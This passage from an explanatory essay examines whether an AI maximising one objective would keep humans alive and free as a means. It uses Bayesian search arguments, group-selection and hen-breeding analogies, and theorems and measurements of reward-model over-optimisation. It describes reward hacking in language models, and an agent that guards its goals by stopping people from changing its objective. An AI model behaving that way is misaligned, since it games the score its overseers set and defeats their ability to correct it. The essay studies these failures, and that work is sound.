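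Schmidhuber quickly found the third option in a different case. He called the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, the stupidest ever. A brain produces about 30 watts and keeping its owner alive takes much more, so the machines would do better with another energy source. He also did not expect every AI to have the objective he favoured. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that users would give AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and said that attempts to ensure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed".

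### xAI's hope about truth

Elon Musk expressed a similar hope when he founded the AI company xAI. In July 2023 remarks quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he said a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, and called the idea the best he could come up with.

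Both comparisons are plausible, but their baselines are a universe without humanity and a planet where nothing much happens. A curious AI would have other choices, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests several. The AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate the rest, perhaps as crudely as a computer game simulates the citizens of a town. It could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting than humans and replace us with them. Even if it began by studying human flourishing, it would eventually learn a lot about the subject and turn to something else. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

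These alternatives depend on what "curious" or "truth-seeking" means, so *If Anyone Builds It* recommends choosing a concrete measure. If every true statement counts equally, random arithmetic equations are an easy source of them. If only the kinds of truth that people tend to express count, there are still ways to produce them that take fewer resources than letting eight billion people live as they please. If the measure is mathematical complexity, Alexander points out that random noise may score higher than humans.

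One could keep adjusting the measure until free and healthy humans scored highest, perhaps with an objective such as "truths about how the people alive now live when they are free and healthy". But this would write human welfare into the objective, so V would no longer be a means to U. Training an AI to have such an objective is a separate problem, and *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that nobody yet knows how to do it.

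### Two aids to the search

Arguments for keeping humans often rely on what an AI would appreciate or recognise. The essay about the learning AI, for example, expects it to recognise humans as valuable sources of information, creativity and inspiration. Arbital's time machine, which emits whatever pulses lead to the most paperclips, can't recognise anything, so it helps to restate the argument for a device of that kind. The claim becomes that, of all the pulses the device could emit, the ones that lead to the most learning also lead to a world where humans flourish. Supporting this claim about physical consequences requires evidence about what else could produce learning from the same matter.

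The device is defined to produce the best output, which no real agent can be sure of doing. It therefore helps us judge whether the best policy serves V, but not whether a particular AI would find that policy.

It also helps to compare the proposal with Arbital's plain strategy of turning everything within reach into 10⁵⁵ paperclips. If someone thinks keeping humans would yield more, we can ask where the extra paperclips would come from.

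Suppose that keeping humans uses a fraction f of the resources, and that their suggestions increase what the AI makes from the rest by a fraction g. The yield is then

$$(1-f)(1+g) \times 10^{55}$$

which is more than 10⁵⁵ only if

$$g > \frac{f}{1-f}$$

The figure of 10⁵⁵ cancels out, so it doesn't matter that it is only illustrative. If humans took 10% of the resources, their suggestions would have to increase the output from the remaining 90% by more than 11%. If they took a billionth, an increase of just over a billionth, or about 10⁴⁶ paperclips, would be enough.

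The comparison is therefore most useful against proposals that would greatly restrict the agent. Arbital uses it to reject the idea that a paperclip maximiser would obey existing property rights, since it is hard to see how the agent could get 10⁵⁵ paperclips under those rules. A proposal that hinders the agent very little may well do better than the plain strategy, but it also has to do better than the plain strategy combined with a source of the same suggestions that takes fewer resources, such as the archive of brains.

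### When the search finds nothing

If we search for a third option and don't find one, how much this tells us depends on how good the search was. Suppose that we start out thinking there is a probability p that a third option exists, and that our search would find it, if it existed, with probability s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one exists after an unsuccessful search is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

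| Chance that the search would find a third option (s) | Starting from p = 50% | Starting from p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Much of the disagreement about superintelligent AI is about s. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *strong uncontainability*, gives a reason to think s is low. Someone from the 10th century who was asked how people in the 20th century cool their houses might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest air conditioning, and even an exact blueprint wouldn't convince them, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. We may be no better at foreseeing the options of an AI that knows things we don't. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could surprise us without being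 cleverer than us, because it might search a part of a complicated domain that humans find difficult to explore.

The objection to this reasoning is that "it would find something" can never be refuted, because any failure to find a third option can be explained by saying we weren't clever enough. This position corresponds to the top row of the table, where s is zero and searching changes nothing. Someone who holds it can still be right, but their conclusion depends entirely on the probability they started with, so they need to justify that probability.

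A cleverer AI might discover better ways to use free and healthy humans as well as better ways to do without them. So, as in the model of many rivals, unseen options count against V only if most of the good ones don't serve V. That is a reasonable assumption for V₂.

In some domains we can be confident that even a very capable agent has no surprising option. Nobody can force a win at tic-tac-toe against a player who makes no mistakes. We know chemistry well enough to be sure no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board.

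*The Power of Intelligence* describes another limit, which is that some important facts about the future are unpredictable at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect large-scale events, and quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from measuring the starting point exactly. If human history is chaotic, an AI couldn't use an archive of brains to work out exactly what the real population would have done next. An AI that wanted to record the actual future of humanity would have to let it happen. But a paperclip maximiser needs only suggestions that work, and it could get those from simulated people whose history went differently.

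Someone who claims that a better option exists should ideally describe it and estimate how much U it would yield. If they can't, they might show that better technology has repeatedly replaced means of the same kind, as it has with many forms of human labour. It isn't enough to say that the AI will be very intelligent. Someone who claims that there is no better option needs more than the fact that nobody has thought of one. They might cite a physical law that rules out substitutes, or show that the option set is small enough to check completely. They might also identify something the agent can't do and give evidence that this limitation will last, or point to capable people who looked hard for a substitute and failed to find one, though they would have profited from it.

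A link that survives the search may still depend on what the agent can do at the time. Arbital uses the term *context disaster* for cases where an AI's options during development don't include π₀, so it behaves well until it becomes more capable.

How sure we need to be also depends on what we intend to do with the conclusion. Suppose we start with a 50% credence that a third option exists, and we run a search that has an 80% chance of finding one if it does. If the search finds none, there is still a 17% chance that one exists. That may be good enough for a forecast, but anyone who relied on it to build the AI would be accepting about a one-in-six chance that the AI had a better option than keeping people alive and well.

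## Guard against stopping at a welcome answer

The last calculation depended on s, the chance that a search would find a third option if one existed. People who hope to find nothing tend to overestimate s. Someone who starts at even odds, finds nothing, and believes s was 80% will put the chance that a third option exists at 17%. If they avoided the most promising places to look, and s was really 10%, they should put it at 47%.

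### Asking for a raise

Arbital compares arguments about the paperclip maximiser to asking for a raise. An employee who wants more money tells the boss that a raise would be good for the company, which may well be true. The boss answers that the company might do even better by spending the money on computer equipment. The employee starts thinking of reasons why computers do little for productivity and salaries do a lot, though they had no opinion about computers a minute earlier.

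We are tempted to treat an imagined AI the same way, as someone to win over. We start from the outcome we want, describe it as a way to make paperclips, and then find fault with any rival plan that would make more. We may do this without consciously lying. Arbital cites the biologist Robert Trivers's observation that deceiving others often begins with deceiving oneself.

An employee with a good case might persuade a boss, and will find out fairly soon whether it worked. A good case makes no difference to a single-objective optimiser. But nobody has watched a paperclip maximiser reject an argument, so a bad argument about one can survive for years.

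### Santa Claus and the opera

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Third Alternative*, describes the same habit in an argument about Santa Claus. The argument is that parents should keep up the false story because believing it gives children a sense of wonder and a reason to behave well. This compares the story only with doing nothing. To inspire wonder, parents could also take their children to watch a Space Shuttle launch or give them science fiction novels. Yudkowsky thinks that bribes improve behaviour only while adults are watching and that praise works better.

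He thinks people mostly fail at the start of the search, by not deciding to look for an alternative, or at the end, by not accepting the one they find. When we look for a way to help others, we keep looking if the one we find would require a large sacrifice, but stop if it does some good and also happens to suit us. One warning sign is that we have begun to argue that a policy is defensible, or better than nothing, rather than that it is the best one.

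A reader of *The Third Alternative* objected that the options don't exclude each other, since a child can believe in Santa and also watch a Space Shuttle launch. The objection is fair, and it applies to AI too. To show that an agent will drop V, we have to find another source of U and also show that it competes with V for something, because otherwise the best policy may use both. Santa and the Space Shuttle hardly compete, but humans and paperclip factories compete for matter and energy.

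In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. That would be quite a coincidence. If there are a hundred places to donate, and how much each helps the arts is unrelated to how much it helps welfare, the chance that the same one is best for both is 1%. The two are probably somewhat correlated, which raises the chance, but the best place to donate for the arts is still unlikely to be the best for welfare, just as the best sprinter is seldom the best discus thrower.

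Oliver's saying so is weak evidence if he would have said it anyway. Let q be the chance that the opera really is best for welfare, and b the chance that an opera lover would claim it was if it wasn't. If opera lovers always make the claim when it is true, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claimed}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,b}$$

If q is 5%, hearing the claim raises the probability to only about 10% when b is 50%, but to 84% when b is 1%. These numbers are invented, but b is probably high for arguments that an AI will need us, because nearly everyone who considers them would like them to be true.

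Lewis adds that Oliver could be biased and right, and that Eleanor should usually keep talking to him. Someone accused of bias can also easily make the same accusation in return. A person who has spent years warning about AI might be reluctant to discover that humans are useful to it after all. The formula describes how much to learn from the fact alone that someone made a claim. If Oliver produces figures on how the opera affects people's welfare, Eleanor can check them.

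Coincidences of this kind are less surprising when there are few options or the two goods are closely correlated. Neither condition obviously holds for a paperclip maximiser and human welfare.

### Animals that were supposed to limit their own breeding

Arbital recommends studying evolutionary biology as a cure for wishful arguments, because biologists used to make them about natural selection. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* recounts that until the mid-1960s, biologists often explained behaviour by the "good of the group". They thought, for example, that a species might reproduce more slowly in anticipation of a food shortage.

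The best-known defender of this idea was the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards. *Levels of Selection*, a set of lecture notes (Sinervo, 1997), lays out his argument. Animals that breed as fast as possible exhaust their food supply and die out. Groups whose members hold back are less likely to go extinct. If the tendency to hold back is heritable, it can spread by *group selection*, even though each animal that holds back leaves fewer young than it could have. In group selection, some groups survive or multiply at the expense of others.

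This compares a restrained group with an unrestrained one. George C. Williams and other critics pointed to a third possibility, which is an unrestrained animal in a restrained group. It benefits from its neighbours' moderation and leaves more young than they do. Suppose that 1% of a group breeds without restraint and leaves three surviving young for every two that the others leave. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained animals grows by half in each generation, so after t generations it is

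$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.5^{\,t}$$

This ratio passes 1 in the twelfth generation, when the cheats become the majority. Group selection could prevent this only if whole groups died out and made way for others at a comparable pace, but groups usually last much longer than individuals.

John Maynard Smith, another leading critic, worked with George Price to develop the concept of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which makes the first part of this reply precise. Once a population has adopted such a strategy, no rare mutant strategy can invade it. Holding back for the sake of unrelated neighbours is not evolutionarily stable.

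The critics said that group selection could work only under conditions that are rare in nature, such as very small groups and very large differences in survival between them. Sinervo describes a case in mice that may meet these conditions, involving a gene variant called the t-allele. Males with one copy pass it on in 85–95% of their sperm instead of half, while males with two copies are sterile. By one calculation the variant should make up 70% of the copies of that gene in a population, but the observed figure was 36%. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and a group dies out if both are sterile. The extinction of such groups could explain the gap.

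### What happened when Wade selected for small populations

Michael Wade tested group selection directly by choosing among whole populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days, he selected populations with many adults in one treatment and populations with few adults in another (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). He did not select among the control populations, so he could see what selection among individuals did by itself.

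Both kinds of group selection worked. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for high numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20. The control populations fell from over 200 adults to near 50. The populations selected for high numbers therefore ended up over three times as large as the controls, though no larger than the controls had been at the start. Something within the populations was pushing numbers down, and Wade's selection for high numbers prevented most of that decline.

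The low-number treatment gave Wynne-Edwards's idea about as favourable a trial as anyone could arrange, because Wade selected small populations directly instead of waiting for large ones to starve. Here, U was a low number of adults and V was restraint in breeding. People who retell the experiment often say that the beetles reached low numbers by eating each other's young. If so, they met U in a way that a biologist hoping for restraint would probably not have considered. A beetle that eats eggs also gets a meal, so it need not sacrifice anything for the group.

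This version is roughly right but too simple. Wade's abstract attributes the differences between treatments "in part" to changes in four traits: cannibalism, fecundity, development time and body weight. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, give cannibalism a larger role, citing later work by Wade and by McCauley and Wade as showing that population size evolved in these beetles through larvae eating eggs. But because fecundity also changed, we can't rule out that some of the difference came from beetles laying fewer eggs, which is closer to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

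People also disagree about which side the beetle results support. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that it doesn't matter how the populations stayed small, as long as they did not exhaust their food. Another replies that the original theory was about traits that harm the individual and benefit the group. The first is right that selecting among groups changed the groups, but that isn't enough to support the argument for restraint, which also predicted how the animals would keep their numbers down.

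Group selection doesn't always have an effect, even in captivity. Baer and colleagues tried to breed a small fish for high and low population size. Every six weeks, they kept the two fullest of the four tanks in each high line and the two emptiest in each low line. After six rounds, they found no response to selection in either direction. They suggest this kind of selection may work only with very small populations or very little migration between them.

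### Hens selected by the cage

A welcome outcome can turn out to be the best means, though it did not with the beetles. William Muir's work on laying hens, published in 1996, is an example. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, describes the method. Muir housed the offspring of each father together in cages of nine, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then the selected hens, living nine to a cage, were dying at about the same rate as unselected hens housed alone, with no cage-mates to attack them.

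Egg production also rose, by 160% in six generations according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. The same article says that when Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell and the hens became extremely violent. The livestock review instead describes a comparison with the unselected hens in single cages, so the fall in production is less certain than the drop in deaths. It is still plausible, because *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports similar reversals in other species. Choosing individual plants for large leaf area gave plants with smaller leaf area, and choosing individual beetles for a high rate of emigration gave lines that emigrated less.

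This is because a hen's egg count depends partly on her cage-mates. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* notes that the most productive hens are also the nastiest, pecking and cannibalising the others. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that breeders therefore distinguish a gene's *direct* effect on the hen that carries it from its *associative* effect on the birds around her.

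As an invented example, suppose a hen lays 200 eggs a year when she and her cage-mates are all peaceful. Being aggressive raises a hen's own total by 30 eggs and lowers the total of each of her eight cage-mates by 10.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 230 | 190 | 1,750 |
| 4 | 200 | 160 | 1,600 |
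| 9 | 150 | – | 1,350 |

In every mixed cage, each aggressive hen lays 40 more eggs than each peaceful one, so a breeder who picks the best hen picks an aggressive one. If the breeder keeps doing this until all nine hens are aggressive, each lays 150 eggs instead of 200. A breeder who picks the best cage gets the peaceful hens. Both breeders want eggs, but only the cage total reflects the eggs lost when aggressive hens keep their victims from laying.

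More generally, let an aggressive hen gain g eggs and cost each of her n − 1 cage-mates c eggs. Choosing by the cage favours peaceful hens only if

$$(n-1)\,c > g$$

In the example, the total loss of 80 eggs is more than 30. If each cage-mate lost only 3 eggs, the total loss would be 24, which is less than 30, and the best cage would be full of aggressive hens. Cage selection protected the hens from whatever reduced the number of eggs, but it would have done nothing about suffering that left the number unchanged.

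According to the livestock review, however, Muir aimed to improve both survival and egg number. To the extent that he scored survival directly, it was part of his objective and not just a means to eggs. But a dead hen lays no eggs, so survival and egg number would be linked even for a breeder who counted only eggs. We can describe and measure that link, and see when it would fail.

### Checking your own argument

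A useful check is to replace V with something you don't care about. Suppose someone argues that a paperclip maximiser should keep humans because their varied experience might lead to useful suggestions. One could argue the same for barnacles, since they live on many kinds of rock and in many kinds of water, and studying them might one day suggest a better way to make paperclips. Most people will immediately think of objections. The machine could study a few barnacles and keep a record, or simulate them, or use their calcium. We should then ask whether the same objections apply to humans.

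Sometimes there is a relevant difference between humans and barnacles. For example, humans can repair a power station. We can add that difference to the argument and look for substitutes for human repair workers. If the only difference we can find is that we would miss the humans, the argument has failed.

It also helps to replace V with something you would hate, such as the stored clones in the symmetry example. If an argument for human freedom works equally well for human captivity, it gives the agent no reason to prefer freedom.

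Yudkowsky suggests looking for alternatives for five minutes by an actual clock, because people otherwise tend to look briefly and report that there weren't any. He also warns against secretly making sure that every alternative is bad. To prevent this, you can give the search to someone who would enjoy proving you wrong, or write down beforehand how you will measure U and what would count as a better option. The employee in Arbital's example might have taken the computers more seriously after agreeing on how to measure productivity.

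Finally, Yudkowsky recommends asking whether you would be glad to find a better alternative or would feel a flash of reluctance. For arguments about AI and human survival, we should expect some reluctance, since the better alternative may be one in which everybody dies. That reluctance is a good reason to spend another five minutes looking for alternatives, though it doesn't make the original argument wrong. People who expect the worst from AI can instead ask whether they would be glad to learn that it had a lasting use for us.

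## Work out how much of the other good the objective pays for

Even when every best policy for U serves V, a single-objective optimiser stops providing more V once doing so no longer raises U. The link between U and V can therefore protect very little of V. To judge how much the link helps people who care about V, we have to find the point where more V stops raising U.

### A factory with ten units to spend

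Suppose the owner of a factory cares only about output and has 10 units of money to spend. The owner spends w of them on the workers' welfare, such as meals, rest and medical care, and the other 10 − w on materials. Healthier workers make more from the same materials, though each extra unit of welfare helps less than the one before. Let output be

$$(10 - w)\sqrt{w}$$

| Spent on welfare (w) | Output |
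|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 11.3 |
| 3.33 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0 |

Output is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{10-w}{2\sqrt{w}} - \sqrt{w} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 10 - w = 2w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{10}{3} \approx 3.33$$

A factory that spends nothing on its workers makes nothing, but the owner still stops spending on them at 3.33 units. If the workers need 6 units to live well, they won't get them, because spending that much would cut output from 12.2 to 9.8.

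The amount depends on how strongly output responds to welfare. If we replace √w with w raised to the power a, the best share of the budget to spend on welfare is a/(1 + a). With a = 0.5 this is a third, as above. With a = 0.1 it is one eleventh, or 0.91 units. The formula doesn't include how much the owner wants the output, for the same reason that a more valuable trip to San Francisco didn't make the $20,000 ticket a better buy.

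A richer owner might not spend more either. Suppose workers reach their maximum productivity at 2 units of welfare. The owner then spends 2 units on welfare whether the budget is 10 or 1,000.

Now suppose the owner can buy machines that need no workers and make m products for each unit spent. Spending everything on machines yields 10m, which is more than 12.17 if m is above about 1.22. The owner could also divide the budget, leaving b units for the part of the factory that people run. The most that part can make is about 0.385 × b^1.5, so the total is

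$$0.385\,b^{1.5} + m(10-b)$$

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is always at one end, where b is either 0 or 10. Welfare spending therefore stays at 3.33 while machines improve, then drops to zero as m passes 1.22. Until then, someone watching how the owner treated the workers would see no sign that the drop was coming. If people and machines were good at different tasks, the decline might be gradual.

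### Why goods that rise together separate at the top

People also infer a link between two goods because they usually occur together. Well-run companies tend to have both high profits and contented staff, so it may seem that an agent that maximized profit would leave the staff very contented.

Gregory Lewis, who invented the opera lover Oliver, explains the problem in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. A baseball's speed when it leaves the pitcher's hand is closely correlated with its speed when it crosses the plate, but the pitches that are fastest at the start are not quite the ones that are fastest at the plate.

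Lewis's explanation in *Why the tails come apart* is geometrical. If we plot many options with U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical one, a correlation makes the points form a tilted ellipse. The ellipse is rounded at its upper right end, so its rightmost point, where U is highest, is a little below its topmost point, where V is highest.

We can calculate the size of the gap if U and V are normally distributed. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. An option whose U is u then has an expected V of

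$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = r\,u$$

An agent that picks the option with the highest U from n independent options therefore gets, on average, r times that U in V.

| Correlation (r) | Options (n) | Highest U, on average | Expected V of that option | Highest V on offer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
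| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 4.86 |

The shortfall in V grows as the search covers more options. At r = 0.9 it nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. Unless r is exactly 1, the chance that the same option is best for both the objective and V falls towards zero as n increases.

But a wider search still raises the expected V of the chosen option. At r = 0.5, it rises from 1.25 with a hundred options to 2.43 with a million, though an agent that cared about V could have had more. In the earlier model of many rivals, a wider search could lose V altogether, whereas here V is a matter of degree. Anyone who would be content with a V of 2 should therefore want the agent to search more widely.

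This reassuring result holds only if the relationship between U and V stays the same even at the highest values of U. If U is instead V plus an independent term that occasionally takes enormous values, the options with the very highest U score that high mostly because of that term, and their V falls back towards the average. V would fall below the average only if high U went with low V for some further reason.

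### When the other good falls

Competition for resources is one such reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose objective includes only some of the things people value.

They describe the state of the world by a list of L attributes, all of which people want more of. The objective, U, depends on fewer than L of them, and V is everything it leaves out. H is how good a state is for people overall, counting every attribute. The main assumptions are as follows.

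- The attributes share resources. More of any one uses up some of a common limit, such as money, land or users' attention, and so leaves less room for the others.
- U rises whenever an attribute it mentions rises, and doesn't depend on the others at all.
- Each attribute has a minimum, below which it can't go.
- The agent keeps going until U is as high as it can be, or increases it without limit if there is no highest value.

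Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from U is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U includes. That would increase U, so the supposed final state would not have been the best one for U.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. H is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the objective because those two are harder to measure. Suppose that none of the four can go below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

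| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | U | V | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 0 | 14.1 |

V falls from the start, but at first people gain more in revenue and engagement than they lose. After the third row, each further gain in U is worth less to them than the V they lose. The last step raises U by 1% and reduces V to zero.

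Going from 16 to 14.1 is a disappointment, not a disaster. The second theorem gives conditions under which H falls below any level we care to name. One is that, for every level, the feasible states at least that good form a *compact* set, which here means a set that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can go low enough. The proof works like this:

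1. Choose a level of H, however low.
2. Of all the feasible states at least that good for people, find the one with the highest U. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
3. Take a little more from an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise one that U mentions. The new state has a higher U than any state in the set.
4. The new state must therefore be outside the set, and so must any state with a U at least as high. An agent that raises U as far as it can ends up below the chosen level.

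Nothing in the argument depends on how the agent searches, or on which attributes the designers left out.

### What the theorem needs

Without shared resources, the proof fails at the third step, because lowering an omitted attribute would free no resources for the agent to use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent has to keep the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable objective rises and falls exactly with H. They acknowledge that it would be hard to make a real machine leave alone many things that nobody has specified.

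The compactness condition can fail if people will trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10 and people care only about the total. An agent that kept converting one into the other without waste would leave the total at 10, so people would be no worse off. The loss in the recommender example comes from diminishing returns, because users mind losing the last of their well-being more than the first.

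The theorem also can't show that a claimed link between V and U is false, because it assumes that more V always leaves less room for U. People who say that an AI would need us deny that assumption. In the factory, raising welfare from 1 to 3.33 also raises output, so the theorem applies only beyond 3.33, where each further unit of welfare reduces output. We can still use it to predict what happens to the part of V that the link doesn't cover.

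Finally, the agent keeps a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people can instead regularly replace it with one that mentions whatever they currently care about most, each round makes them better off, as long as the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. If the agent might waste resources, the only plan sure to do no harm is to switch it off at once. People must also remain able to change the objective, and an agent that protects its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, would have a reason to stop them.

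Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that goods compete. They argue that most possible states of the world are worth little to us, while the present one is worth a good deal. An untrained robot will fall over and do no harm, but a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary objective will bring about some unusual state of the world, and most of those are bad. To get a better outcome, the designer has to put enough information about human preferences into the objective. The minimum amount, in bits, grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach.

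As an invented example, suppose a perfect score is 1, the lowest safe score is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective would achieve roughly 0.01. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being within the agent's reach, the formula from Marklund and colleagues requires at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A designer could supply that much, so it would take more extreme numbers to show that safety requires an impractical amount of information. Marklund and colleagues think real cases have such numbers. Describing one possible history of a company's software might take terabytes, and a designer might have to describe millions or billions of histories.

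Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help you predict how good any other is. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the requirement is still very large. But human preferences probably have much more structure than either version allows. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent that optimises gently enough can make things better even if its objective contains very little information.

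### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have measured this rise and fall in language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's score is U, and the real quality of the answers is V. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the score but actual quality "stops improving and eventually gets worse" (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

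The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

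One method was *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the small model scores highest. They measured how far this moves the answers from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which for best-of-n is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.19 for the better of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. The gain in gold score followed the curve

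$$\alpha\sqrt{K} - \beta K$$

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is greatest when √K = α/(2β) and has vanished when √K is twice that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000. A slightly different formula fitted reinforcement learning, where the language model itself changes to earn a higher score. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them did less damage.

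Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models that miss relevant features or score answers unlike those they were trained on, because random errors in the reward model don't explain it. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always selects for some quality too, as in the calculation with r. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a similar case.

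*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

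Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the counterexample of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Wahi also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In a case of his own, changing a prompt to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before, so U rose a lot while V stayed the same.

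The curve we get depends on where the reward model's errors are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurately the reward model scores the best answers, not on its average accuracy. This fits the ellipse, since strong optimisation leaves only the answers near the tip.

More human feedback helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in true quality that they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their theory puts the most that anyone can gain at about

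$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where σ is how much true quality varies and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit, and only more feedback will. If we ignore p, having 500 times as many comparisons, as in their experiment, raises the limit by only about 40%. They compare the whole process to picking the largest of many normally distributed numbers with noisy information, which is close to the model behind the table of correlations.

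Collecting new feedback as the language model changes resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the objective. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this for four rounds, each time gathering preferences about the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. Over-optimisation shrank, especially when they kept the data from every earlier round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The models they trained were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and a gold model again stood in for people. A gold model has errors of its own that none of these experiments can detect, which also limits the results of Gao and of Aouad.

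Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and other texts. They predict the gain in quality before any optimisation takes place, with a curve of the same form as Gao's:

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

A is proportional to the correlation between the score and the human ratings. B depends on how good the high-scoring texts are, which the correlation doesn't measure, so two scores with the same correlation can have different curves. A and B together predicted the ratings of held-out texts better than A alone.

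They tested this only up to K = 0.1, which is a smaller change than choosing the better of two answers, while Gao's experiments went up to K = 10. They make no forecast beyond the range they tested, and a negative B shows only that the gain is starting to level off. The finding that U and V rise together at K = 0.1 is therefore good evidence about gentle optimisation, but very little evidence about an agent that pushes U as high as it can.

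## Test the argument from trade

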